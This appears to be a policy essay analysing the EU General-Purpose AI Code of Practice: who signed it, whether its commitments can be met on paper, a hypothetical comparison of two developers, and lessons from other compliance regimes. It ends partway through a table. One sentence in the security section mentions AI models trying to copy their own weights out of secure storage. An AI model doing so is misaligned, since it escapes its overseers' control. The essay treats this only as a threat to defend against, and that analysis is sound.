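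The number of companies the European Commission lists as having signed the whole Code fell from 28 in April 2026 to 21 in September. Eight companies, including Lawise, Humane Technology and Virtuo Turing, were no longer listed, and one, AI Studio Delta, was new. None of the large developers left. The Commission gives no reason for the changes on its page. The eight may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have removed companies that turned out not to provide a general-purpose model. Either way, the number of signatories on a given day is a poor measure of lasting commitment.

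A bigger problem is that the leading signatories describe the Code as a continuation of what they were already doing. OpenAI wrote in July 2025 that signing "reinforces" its existing measures. It cited its Preparedness Framework, a policy for managing severe risks that dates from 2023, and its system cards reporting its tests of major models. Anthropic wrote that the Frameworks under the Code "build upon" its Responsible Scaling Policy. On 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) again described the Code as building on the company's earlier work.

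If these descriptions are accurate, OpenAI and Anthropic signed honestly, but the AI Office learns little from their signatures except that both companies expect to keep doing roughly what they did in 2024. To show that the Code led either company to make a model safer, one would have to find measures that the company adopted after signing and would not have adopted otherwise.

The Code's resemblance to companies' existing practices has two possible explanations, which are hard to tell apart from outside. The drafters may have looked for the best existing practice and written it down, in which case a company that already met the Code deserves credit. Or the companies may have helped to keep the Code close to what they were willing to do. OpenAI wrote that its work had been "instrumental" in informing "a workable Code of Practice based on industry best practices", which is consistent with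 both explanations. Both probably happened, in proportions that vary by commitment.

Still, signing could matter later even if it changes nothing at first. A company can rewrite its own safety policy whenever it likes. Anthropic regards such revisions as a strength, and they often are, but a company under commercial pressure could also use them to drop a safeguard. A company that has signed the Code must keep its Framework consistent with the Code's measures or give up the benefits of adherence. The Code may therefore be better at stopping careful developers from becoming less careful than at making them more careful, provided the AI Office notices when a company drops a safeguard.

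Refusing to sign is just as hard to interpret. Meta could run the same tests as OpenAI and still dislike the Code for the reasons Kaplan gave. xAI's signature on the safety chapter doesn't establish that it takes more care than Meta. Comparing xAI and Meta would require knowing which risks each company tests its models for and what it does when a test goes badly.

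## Can the Code's safety commitments be met on paper alone?

A signatory could carry out much of the Safety and Security chapter by producing documents, but some measures require tests that draw out what a model can really do, or safeguards that withstand attack. The most important decision, whether a model is safe enough to release, is partly a matter of paperwork. The signatory has to justify the decision to the AI Office, but it judges the risk by criteria it wrote itself.

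### What each commitment takes

The table sorts the measures by what a company has to do, based on the Future of Life Institute's reproduction of the full text. A named step is an action the company can complete, such as sending a report. A result has to be true of the model or the company, whatever the documents contain. The table omits Commitment 9 because it covers serious incidents.

| Commitment | Document or named step | Judgement about risk | Result |
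|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Framework | Write it, apply it, log changes, send it to the AI Office (1.1 to 1.4) | Whether it is still adequate (1.3) | None |
| 2. Identification | Compile a list and include four specified risks (2.1) | Which other risks are systemic, and which scenarios to develop (2.1, 2.2) | None |
| 3. Analysis | Gather information, run tests, monitor after release (3.1, 3.2, 3.5) | How harm could come about, how likely and how severe it is (3.3, 3.4) | Tests that are valid and reproducible (3.2) |
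| 4. Acceptance | Define measurable tiers of risk (4.1) | Whether the risk is acceptable, and with what margin (4.1) | No release without a finding that it is (4.2) |
| 5. Safety | None | Which safeguards are appropriate (5.1) | Safeguards robust enough under attack (5.1) |
| 6. Security | Write a security goal, install listed controls (6.1, 6.2) | Which attackers to expect (6.1) | Security that meets the goal (6.2) |
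| 7. Model Report | Describe the model, attach results, update the report (7.1, 7.3 to 7.7) | Why the risk is acceptable (7.2) | None |
| 8. Responsibility | Assign roles (8.1) | How much staff, money and compute the work needs (8.2) | A healthy risk culture (8.3) |
| 10. Documentation | Keep records (10.1) | Whether publishing a summary is necessary (10.2) | None |

The Framework is probably the easiest of these to produce on paper. It must cover the company's criteria for acceptable risk, the safeguards needed at each level of risk, and forecasts of when its models will reach the next level. The company must finish it at least two weeks before releasing the model. METR, which evaluates frontier models, has published an outline for one, with each heading marked by the clause it comes from (METR, 2025). A competent policy team could fill in this outline without anyone changing the model.

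Measure 1.3 is harder to satisfy on paper alone. At least once a year, the company has to check whether it kept to its own Framework and record any instances where it didn't, with the reasons. If it does this honestly, any lapses it records are evidence against it. But Measure 1.4 only requires the company to send the AI Office the Framework and its updates, so the Office may have to ask for this self-assessment.

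Commitment 2 requires every signatory to analyse four of the five large-scale harms on the Commission's list, including biological attacks and loss of control. For other risks, including most risks to fundamental rights, the signatory compiles a list and decides which are systemic. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes this as a compromise, after considerable tension over whether the Code should concentrate on extreme risks. The compromise makes it easiest to comply on paper for risks outside the four. A company could list discrimination, describe its sources, and conclude in a paragraph that it isn't systemic.

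Commitment 3 mixes strict and lenient requirements. Companies must use state-of-the-art techniques to get the best performance out of a model, and must match what a relevant attacker could get out of it. But they can choose how to gather background information (web searches are one suggested method), and they can express the final estimate of a risk as a single word such as "moderate".

Monitoring after release could also become a formality, because the suggested methods include collecting user feedback and providing incident forms. The AI Office seems to want more. At a meeting of the Signatory Taskforce on 17 July 2026, it said that analysing how people use a model can be part of this monitoring and inform several steps of the risk assessment, according to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026), an article in a German trade magazine.

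### Criteria that the company writes itself

Measure 4.1 gives a company the most freedom. For each of the four specified risks, the company must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It must then explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justify why this method ensures that the risk is acceptable.

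These rules determine the form of the criteria but not how strict they are. A company could set the threshold for its first serious tier so high that none of its models would reach it for years. The rule requiring an unreached tier is sensible, because a company whose model had reached the top tier would otherwise have no rule for its next model. But the company can satisfy it by adding another tier at the top.

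The company also has to leave a safety margin for possible mistakes, such as a test that underestimated the model or a safeguard that users can get around. Even a small margin would be useful, because it obliges the company to think about its own errors. The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk", but the Code gives no figure, so the company decides how large an error to allow for.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that providers still partly define compliance by their own criteria. They decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. That last point is slightly too strong for signatories, who must describe and justify their acceptance criteria in the Framework and, under Measure 10.1, keep track of key decisions and show them to the AI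 Office on request. But the public may see none of this, and Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

The Code's drafters defined its tiers by model capabilities rather than setting a maximum level of risk. Established risk management standards typically rely on explicit methods for deciding how much risk is tolerable, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), whereas frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds. A capability threshold is easier to measure, but it describes what a model can do, not how likely anyone is to be harmed. A limit such as "less than a one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic per year" would make the aim clearer, but it would encourage companies to invent the probability, because nobody has enough data to estimate it well. The drafters' choice is therefore defensible, but it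 means that a company can respect every tier without knowing how much risk it has accepted.

Some developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of other available models. According to the same paper, this baseline keeps shifting, so the total risk can grow unnoticed. Suppose each new model adds 10% to the risk of the most dangerous model already on the market, and each developer considers 10% acceptable. After eight such releases, the risk has more than doubled (1.1^8 ≈ 2.14).

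Measure 4.1 doesn't mention marginal risk. At the July meeting, the AI Office took the position that companies may invoke marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with strict requirements for evidence and procedure. If the AI Office holds companies to this, they would lose an easy way to relax the criteria.

### The decision to release

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if the systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable". The signatory makes this determination itself, so a company that sincerely misjudges a dangerous model hasn't broken this measure, though it may have broken the measures on testing or safety margins. The Code doesn't require the AI Office to approve the decision before release.

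If the company finds the risk unacceptable, or can reasonably foresee that it will soon become so, it has to take "appropriate measures" before proceeding. It withholds the model, restricts access to it, recalls it or adds safeguards, as necessary, and then assesses the risks again. Because this requirement covers development as well as release, a company might have to stop training a model that it has no immediate plans to sell.

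This rule probably constrains companies more than its circular wording suggests. It forbids a company to conclude that a model is too dangerous and release it anyway because a competitor is about to do the same. The company could still loosen its criteria shortly before the release, but it would be hard to do so quietly, because it has to explain in the Framework's changelog how and why it changed them, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days.

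### A minimum standard for security

Commitment 6 leaves less to the company's discretion because it sets a minimum. A signatory writes a Security Goal that names the attackers it wants to keep out, which must include "non-state external threats". The glossary defines these as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the operation and already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks. The company also has to plan for insiders, including AI models that try to copy their own weights out of secure storage.

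The definition of outside attackers does not include governments. The company must also consider "other expected threat actors", so a leading developer could hardly ignore foreign intelligence services. But the company decides for itself which actors to expect, including whether to expect a state with a much larger budget.

The Code then pairs objectives with specific controls. To prevent theft of the weights, for instance, a company keeps a registry of every device that stores them and encrypts the weights with at least 256-bit security. It may depart from a listed control only if the alternative achieves the same objective. Implementing every listed control may still not be enough, because Measure 6.2 requires mitigations that meet the Security Goal, "including" the listed ones, and the glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum. A company that had every listed control but left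 an obvious vulnerability in its network would not have carried out the measure.

The checks on these commitments are weaker. The Code provides for independent security reviews only where "internal expertise is inadequate", and a company is likely to consider its own expertise adequate. It also provides for frequent red-teaming, in which hired attackers try to break in, but only "as appropriate".

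A model is exempt from all of Commitment 6 if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download, presumably because nobody gains much by stealing a model weaker than one they can already get. It is unclear whether the exemption covers a model that is weaker overall but better in one area, such as biology. A company reading the wording literally could claim the exemption based on average test scores, although assessing the risk would mean comparing dangerous capabilities separately.

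### The case for release, in writing

The Model Report contains the fullest account of why a company thinks its model is safe enough. Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification, including the safety margins, and a description of how the company reached its decision. It also requires the company to list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. A vague condition, such as "if capabilities change materially", commits the company to very little. But if the company writes "our reasoning fails if someone finds a reliable way past the biology filter", the AI Office knows exactly what to look for, and the company has to update the report if it happens.

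Measure 7.3 requires the company to support its justification with evidence. The company must hand over all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks and explain how it ran and scored the tests. For each relevant evaluation, it must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. A vague justification is easy to write, but it's harder to make a poor experiment look good when the AI Office can read the samples and ask for more.

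A company can send the AI Office its justification for a release before the evidence. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must contain the reasons for proceeding and any important changes to the wider risk landscape, but it need not include the test results. The AI Office may therefore have the company's conclusions for up to three weeks after a release without the data to check them.

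The paperwork is meant to make claims about risk checkable. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes a pipeline in which evaluations produce the claims, documentation makes them auditable, and incident reports show where those claims fell short. This seems right. A false statement in a Model Report is more useful to a regulator than silence because the regulator can later prove it wrong, but this benefit depends on somebody doing the audit.

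### Who is responsible, and the study of Commitment 8

Measure 8.1 is the closest the chapter comes to a checklist. A company has to assign four kinds of responsibility: overseeing risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving the board assurance that it is adequate. The Code presumes that the company has fulfilled this measure if, as appropriate for its risks, it adopts a specific arrangement with a board-level committee or independent body, named executives and internal audit. (This presumption covers only the one measure and says nothing about conformity with the Act.)

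The executive who monitors systemic risk must not also run a business activity that may create it, such as research or product development. This separation could make a real difference, but a company could still appoint a chief risk officer and ignore them. Measures 8.2 and 8.3 address this by requiring appropriate resources and a healthy risk culture. The Code suggests good signs of such a culture, such as staff saying in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns, but these are only examples.

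The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published by the EU's Publications Office on 28 October 2026, examines how to interpret Commitment 8 and what providers should prioritise. It focuses on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification. The legal analysis starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, then considers the surrounding text and related law, and then the purpose. It also applies general principles of EU law, including *effet utile*, which favours the reading that makes a rule effective. The study then describes how the measures reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries and makes recommendations based on its analysis, with a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

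Companies need to know what to do, and a checklist derived from a text's purpose is better than one that each company writes for itself. But companies may treat completing the checklist as the goal. That risk is smallest for a measure like 8.1, because anyone can verify whether a risk officer also runs product development. A checklist for Measure 4.1 would be much harder to write, since the right criteria depend on what the model can do.

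### Provisions against a literal reading

The drafters anticipated companies that would follow the wording of the commitments without serving their purpose. In recital (i), Samwald and colleagues ask that every commitment be read in light of the chapter's objective, and they call this "purposive interpretation" particularly important because AI develops so quickly. The recital also ties the chapter to any guidance that the AI Office issues on the Act.

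A recital explains a text but doesn't create a duty by itself, so the glossary may have more force. It defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. The word appears throughout the chapter, which makes that purpose part of the measures. A company therefore can't call a safeguard appropriate merely because it matches an example in the text.

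Interpreting by purpose has limits, though. Neither the objective nor the Act sets a level of risk that a company has to meet, so honest people can disagree about what the objective requires. A company can also appeal to purpose in its own defence. Recital (c) makes the depth of assessment and documentation proportionate to the risk, so the company can argue that a longer test would have served no purpose for its model.

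In Recital (f), the signatories recognise that if a provider can demonstrate "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" through alternative means that are more efficient, these innovations should count as advancing the state of the art. The recital does not permit providers to skip a measure. But because several measures call for state-of-the-art methods, a company with a better method could probably use the recital to defend it.

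The recital is one of the few places where the chapter refers to safety outcomes, and the burden of proof is on the company. For security, the company could show that hired attackers failed to break in. For a rare catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic, nobody can observe enough outcomes to compare two methods. The company would have to rely on test scores or expert opinion, and the dispute would again be about whether those are good evidence.

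### Provisions that loosen the duties

The most important relief is for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, a model must not introduce any materially different way for the harm to happen, and it must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on lightweight benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities. The company must also have no other reason to think the model is riskier. A qualifying model needs no independent external evaluation for the risk in question, and the company doesn't have to publish a summary of its Model Report. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates of the report.

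This saves companies from repeating expensive tests on a slightly cheaper version of an existing model, and repeating them would make nobody safer. The problem is that the model used as a safe reference may never have gone through the Code's full assessment. A model qualifies if it was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 and the company has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

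The company may also disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk. These increases could add up over a series of models, leaving the last much more capable than the first. The Code partly guards against this by requiring a wide enough safety margin and no reasonable grounds to suspect a material increase in risk, but it doesn't say that a company must compare each model with the original reference.

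The exceptions to external evaluation matter because experts value it. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts, and between 62% and 87% agreed that third-party audits before release were effective, depending on the type of risk. This is expert opinion, and no one has measured how much such audits reduce harm. The Code excuses a company from external evaluation if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, fails to find a qualified evaluator. The company must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

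A company that dislikes outside scrutiny could design its search for external evaluators to fail by setting a tight schedule and offering unattractive terms. That would contradict the purpose of the rule and might not count as a genuine effort. But proving that the company meant the search to fail would be difficult, because few people can test a frontier model for biological or cyber risks.

A signatory publishes summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. It may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. Removing some details, such as how to get round a biology filter, is sensible. But the company makes the first judgement about whether publication is necessary, and outsiders who read a summary can't tell how much it leaves out.

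### How the drafts moved away from indicators

The reliance on words like "appropriate" was partly a drafting choice. The first draft, which the chairs published on 14 November 2024, set out principles for measures, sub-measures and key performance indicators (KPIs), according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A KPI is a figure or other marker that shows whether a company has carried out a measure. At that stage, the chairs planned to include KPIs in the final text "where relevant" (IEU Monitoring, 2024).

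The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, of 19 December 2024, included example key performance indicators (KPIs), some quantitative and others more qualitative. The chairs called them preliminary and asked for feedback. The third draft, of 11 March 2025, dropped them. LexisNexis (2025) described the change as a shift from prescriptive rules to results-focused expectations, which gave providers more freedom in how they achieved the Code's aims. The third draft had 16 safety and security commitments, according to the European Commission, and the final version has ten.

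In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs presented the draft as an effort to streamline, clarify and simplify. They had good reason to avoid fixed numbers, since an indicator based on the tests of early 2025 would soon have been out of date. When the Code came out, they acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints. They also wanted the AI Office to keep publishing guidance on how to comply, which makes more sense for broad measures than for precise ones.

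Google's and Meta's complaints about the final Code also suggest, but don't prove, that companies had the KPIs removed. But Kutterer and Karathanasis (2025) wrote in *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, four days before the third draft, that conflicting interests and growing political pressure were overshadowing the debate.

Bryson (2025), in *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice*, reported critics' concern that the drafting was a "Trojan Horse". They suspected that regulatory amateurs, many of them currently or formerly paid by companies opposed to EU digital regulation, were bypassing the EU's legitimate procedures. This report of their suspicions doesn't show that anyone weakened a particular clause.

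The KPIs probably wouldn't have prevented paper compliance by themselves. An indicator such as the number of hours spent attacking a model is easy to verify, but a company can fill the hours with attacks it knows will fail. Results-focused rules would be an improvement if the Code included ways to measure results, but it mostly doesn't, so the third draft gave up some checkable steps without gaining a way to check outcomes. Many of the figures left in the final text, such as the 20-day search for evaluators and the five random samples, concern procedure.

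### Two companies assess the same biological risk

Two hypothetical signatories have equally capable models. Company L tries to satisfy the letter of the Code, while Company R tries to address the risk itself. Both have to assess whether their model could help someone build a biological weapon. The figures that follow are invented.

Commitment 2 requires both companies to include the risk, because it is one of the four the Code specifies. L develops one scenario, in which a beginner asks the model for instructions. R adds three more, in which someone with laboratory training uses the model to find out why an experiment failed, a user gets around the safeguards, and a thief removes the safeguards from stolen weights. L considers one scenario to be the "appropriate" number that the Code calls for.

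For Commitment 3, both companies test how well the model solves practical laboratory problems. L uses 50 questions. Its team gets 20 business days, the period the Code gives as an example, but spends most of them building the test, leaving two to improve the prompts. The model answers 26 questions correctly, or 52%. R uses 500 questions of the same kind and gives its specialists ten weeks with a version of the model that has no safeguards. They get it to answer 320 correctly, or 64%. R also runs an uplift study, which compares people who have the model's help with people who don't.

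Under Commitment 4, both companies' Frameworks include the same tier, which a model reaches by matching the human experts' score of 60%. L adds a safety margin of five percentage points, so it would treat 55% as reaching the tier. Its model scored 52%, and L finds the risk acceptable. But the test has only 50 questions, so the 95% confidence interval for that score is roughly 38% to 66%, and L's margin is smaller than the sampling error. R's model has reached the tier, so R has to add safeguards and assess the risk again before it can proceed.

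L also trains its model to refuse dangerous requests and filters what users type. The Code lists both as example safeguards under Commitment 5. L tests them against a collection of published attacks, and they block 98%. R does the same, with the same result. R then pays specialists to invent new attacks, and the specialists get past the safeguards in six hours. R improves the filter, limits the most detailed biology answers to vetted researchers, repeats the attacks, and only then concludes that the risk is acceptable.

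The companies' files for the AI Office under Commitment 7 have a lot in common:

| In the Model Report | Company L | Company R |
|---|---|---|
| Biological risk identified | Yes | Yes |
| Tier for biological risk | 60% | 60% |
| Published attacks blocked | 98% | 98% |
| Final rating of the risk | Low | Low |
| Model's test score | 52% | 64% |
| Confidence interval | Not given | 60% to 68% |
| New attacks by specialists | None tried | Succeeded, then blocked after changes |
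| External evaluation | Call for evaluators found nobody | Report attached |
| When the justification would fail | "Material change in capabilities" | Named events, such as a new way past the filter |

L has probably not adhered to the Code, even though it believes it followed the wording. The chapter requires tests to have internal validity, and its glossary mentions large enough samples as one way to show this. Two days of prompting is unlikely to count as state-of-the-art, and safeguards tested only against well-known attacks may not be "sufficiently robust". Someone who understands the test and has time to examine it is needed to establish any of this.

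The random samples might expose L, for example by showing that the model refused some questions instead of trying to answer them, which would artificially lower its score. But if it refused 10 of the 50 questions, five random samples would include no refusals about 31% of the time. The AI Office would then have to be suspicious enough to ask for more samples.

The companies' public summaries would differ even less, because a published summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards. Both companies could write that they tested for biological risk, blocked nearly all known attacks and found the remaining risk low. A hurried reader of the full reports might wrongly conclude that R's model is the more dangerous one, because R's report contains the higher score, the tier reached and the successful attack.

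## When do voluntary codes change conduct, and when only documents?

Voluntary codes tend to change conduct when outsiders can tell good conduct from bad, or when the companies themselves would lose heavily from the harm the code is meant to prevent. Otherwise, a company can usually get most of the benefit from the documents alone. Evidence from other industries mostly fits this pattern, although none of them closely resembles frontier AI.

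Company L, the hypothetical developer that followed the letter of the Code, is an example of paper compliance. It produced the documents and took the steps that the rule named without reducing the risk the rule was meant to address. L could do this without being dishonest, just by spending its money where the AI Office was likely to notice.

### Effort moves to what others can measure

Economists treat this as a problem between a principal, who wants work done, and an agent, who does it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) illustrates it with a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

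In the model, a teacher divides effort between a measured task (basic skills) and an unmeasured one (higher-order thinking). The school pays a fixed wage plus an amount α for each unit of measured performance. If the teacher does some of both, the best value of α is:

α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² · (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the school of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much doing one task adds to the burden of the other. The denominator adjusts for the teacher's dislike of risk (r) and the noise in the scores (σ²). It is always positive, so whether to reward test scores at all depends on the sign of the numerator.

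If B₁ is 1, B₂ is 5 and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, the numerator is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, and the school does better without the bonus. If teaching basic skills made the other task easier, so that C₁₂/C₂₂ was −0.5, the numerator would be 3.5 and a bonus would be a good idea.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a more extreme result, about a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not how carefully they work, and a job done without any care is worthless. The builder is assumed to do some careful work without extra pay. If the builder minds only the total effort, any bonus for punctuality shifts all of that effort away from careful work. The best contract therefore pays a fixed sum, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

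Under the Code, the AI Office can easily check whether a Framework arrived on time, but not how hard a company's testers tried to draw out a dangerous ability. If the same researchers write the reports and test the models, penalties for late documents could make a careful developer less safe by taking time away from testing. A developer can hire more people, but few are able to test a model for biological or cyber risks. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. For a developer, this would mean leaving the documents to a policy team, which saves the researchers' time but makes it easier to produce a Framework that has little to do with the researchers' work.

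Much depends on whether producing a document takes effort away from the real work or makes that work easier (the sign of C₁₂). A company has to run an evaluation before it can attach five random samples from it to its Model Report, but it can describe its risk culture without improving it. The theory is therefore a reason not to penalise companies over descriptions of that kind alone, and a fairly good reason to demand raw test results.

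### A penalty large enough for the documents only

This example uses invented numbers to show how a company might decide how much to do after signing. Suppose the Commission fines a company EUR 100 million if it discovers missing documents and another EUR 100 million if it discovers weak safeguards. The probability of discovery is 0.8 for missing documents and 0.1 for weak safeguards. The documents cost EUR 5 million and real safeguards cost EUR 30 million.

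| What the company does | Cost of the work (EUR million) | Expected fines (EUR million) | Total (EUR million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 80 + 10 = 90 | 90 |
| Documents only | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Safeguards only | 30 | 80 | 110 |
| Both | 35 | 0 | 35 |

A company that thinks only about fines will produce the documents but not the safeguards, because the documents cost EUR 5 million and reduce expected fines by EUR 80 million, while the safeguards cost EUR 30 million and reduce them by EUR 10 million.

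If safeguards cost EUR 30 million and the fine for omitting them is EUR 100 million, a company can expect to save money by adopting them only when the probability of detection exceeds 0.3. If that probability is 0.1, the fine would have to exceed EUR 300 million. The Act caps fines at 3% of turnover, so the Commission could impose one that large only on a company with a turnover above EUR 10 billion.

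The company may also want safeguards for its own sake. Even at the low detection rate, they are worth their cost if they reduce its expected accident losses by more than EUR 20 million. Eliminating a 2% chance of an accident that would cost the company EUR 1 billion would exactly break even. But this calculation includes only the company's own losses. If criminals use its model to shut down hospitals, the patients' losses count only to the extent that courts make the company pay or customers leave.

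The risk of detection and a provider's own expected losses from accidents both add to its incentive to strengthen its safeguards. If the AI Office had a 0.2 probability of catching weak safeguards, an expected accident loss of EUR 10 million would be enough to make stronger ones worthwhile.

The example so far assumes that the documents don't affect the chance of detection, which is too pessimistic. Suppose an informative Model Report raises the chance of exposing weak safeguards from 0.1 to 0.35. A company that sends one without real safeguards now has a total expected cost of EUR 40 million (5 + 35), so it would rather build the safeguards for a total of EUR 35 million. But if it could send a vague report instead, its expected cost without safeguards would still be only EUR 15 million. Requiring reports therefore improves safety only if the AI Office refuses vague ones.

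The example also leaves out people who want their models to be safe regardless of the fines. Many people at frontier developers want this, and a company they run might buy the safeguards anyway. The calculation matters more when the company is short of money or time, or when the people running it don't share that motive.

### When the law rewards the programme

Under US federal sentencing guidelines introduced in 1991, a convicted company with an "effective" compliance programme can reduce its fine by up to 60%, as Krawiec explains in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). If the company in the example got 60% off for its documents, the fine for weak safeguards would fall to EUR 40 million. The safeguards would then save the company money only if the probability of detection exceeded 0.75.

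The Commission may reduce fines for companies that adhere to the Code. It can avoid this problem by refusing the reduction to a company whose safeguards turn out to be weak. If it rewards complete documents instead, it will weaken the most important incentive, which is to make the safeguards work.

Krawiec argues that a company can easily mimic the signs of an effective programme, such as a written code, training, a reporting system and a senior officer in charge. Courts have trouble telling afterwards whether any of it worked. She found only three large studies that tested the kind of programme the guidelines recommend, and none showed a deterrent effect. One of them compared the conduct codes of 485 corporations with the actions that four federal agencies took against them between 1973 and 1980, and found little relationship.

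The most recent of the three, on violations of workplace safety law, found that the programmes made no difference overall, but that companies with them had more wilful and repeated violations. The researchers speculated that some companies used the programmes to hide their managers' involvement. Companies may instead have adopted programmes because they had already been in trouble. The correlation alone can't show that the programmes caused the violations.

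Krawiec thinks most managers are sincere about compliance programmes, and she doesn't claim the programmes are inherently bad. Only two organisations received the discount between 1994 and 2001, fewer than the guidelines suggest. It probably influenced mainly companies that hoped to qualify.

Krawiec's account of harassment law may be the most useful warning for the Code. The US Supreme Court allowed employers to cite an anti-harassment policy as part of their defence in some cases, but never ruled that a policy was enough. According to Krawiec, many lower courts treated it as enough anyway, and some employers escaped liability for proven and severe harassment. The Code similarly gives signatories no presumption of conformity, but one could develop in practice if busy officials start to accept complete paperwork as proof of compliance.

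Doreen McBarnet, a sociologist of law, used the term "creative compliance" for companies obeying the letter of the law in order to defeat its purpose, whereas Krawiec worries about companies that break the law behind a respectable programme. McBarnet's best-known examples come from accounting, where companies arranged their borrowing so that it fell outside the definition of a debt they had to report. *Compliant Subversion* (Hutt 2017) describes a related practice, in which people work around court-made protections while formally complying with them. For example, some police officers give suspects the required warnings but still undermine the warnings' purpose.

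Under the Code, a developer could practise creative compliance by releasing a model in many small steps so that each version qualified as "similarly safe" to the last. The Code's drafters tried to prevent this by tying the commitments to their purpose. McBarnet and Christopher Whelan were cautious about this remedy in *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991). Companies faced with a broad principle press the regulator to clarify it, and enough clarifications turn it back into detailed rules that companies can work around.

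People can also break the letter of a rule while keeping to its purpose. Meers, Halliday and Tomlinson (2023), in *Creative Non-compliance*, examine people who did this under Covid-19 lockdown rules. A developer with a better safety method than the Code's could do the same, and an official with a checklist might mark that developer down.

### Why regulators still ask for procedures

Regulators often have no better option than to make companies plan and manage their own risks. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes such planning rules from rules that prescribe a technology and rules that set a result. Prescribing a technology works when companies are alike and their methods are stable. Setting a result works when the regulator can easily measure it. Planning rules make most sense when neither condition holds.

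Frontier AI fits this description well, because catastrophes are too rare to measure and safeguards soon go out of date. Developers also know far more about their models than the AI Office does. Frontier AI has far fewer companies than the industries Coglianese and Lazer studied, which should make it easier for officials to understand each one, but the technology changes faster.

A duty to plan can also lead a company to improvements it would not have looked for on its own. Massachusetts requires companies that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to analyse how they could use less, but doesn't require them to carry out the plan. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. The figure is self-reported, and one small project was enough to count, but it suggests that some managers find useful improvements only when they are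 required to look.

The Code's procedures have similar merits. A manager who must justify a release in writing has to ask what could go wrong, and a colleague who disagrees has something specific to challenge. Naming the person responsible makes it harder to assume that somebody else checked. If the model later causes harm, investigators can establish what the company knew and who decided to proceed. Even a poor first version of the document brings these benefits.

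Coglianese and Lazer also model when a duty to plan is enough by itself. In their model, a company first decides whether to plan and then, once it knows the costs and benefits, whether to act. If acting is profitable, the regulator only needs to penalise a failure to plan. If acting costs the company more than it gains, the regulator has to penalise inaction separately. They think the second case is probably the most common.

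The same distinction probably applies among the Code's own commitments. Securing model weights protects an asset worth billions to the developer, so a company that studies the threat properly has good reason to act on what it finds. Limiting a model's answers on biology annoys paying customers and mostly protects other people, so a developer is more likely to need outside pressure to do it.

In one of the model's examples, a company sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal something worth USD 1 million to it, and a 10% chance that it will reveal something the regulator will then force it to do at a cost of USD 2 million. The expected value of planning is −USD 100,000, so the company prefers not to plan. An AI developer has the same reason to avoid thorough testing if a bad result would force it to delay a release. The AI Office therefore has to penalise poor testing as well as inaction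 after bad results.

Rules that require companies to plan for hazards can do some good even when the plans are poor, as happened in food safety. In the late 1990s the US government began to require meat and poultry plants to identify hazards, choose the points in production where they could control them, and keep records. In 2000 and 2001, inspectors reviewed 47 plants in depth and found significant violations in 44, nearly always including an incomplete hazard analysis. Yet the prevalence of Salmonella in meat had fallen by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product.

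Coglianese and Lazer note that these before-and-after figures don't control for other causes. The government had also introduced limits on Salmonella and tested meat samples against them, which may explain part of the fall. Combining written plans with testing is worth copying where possible, because test results don't depend on how well a plant writes its plan.

Their figures from other programmes have the same weakness. Massachusetts reported a 41% fall in the use of toxic chemicals between 1990 and 1999, but pollution also fell faster than average in several New England states without a law like the one in Massachusetts. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but the main federal rule on managing chemical hazards dates only from 1992.

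### How far other codes resemble this one

The table compares the Code's safety chapter with the food rules and with three schemes that companies join voluntarily.

| Scheme | Sanctions | Inspection | Companies or sites | How measurable the harm is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
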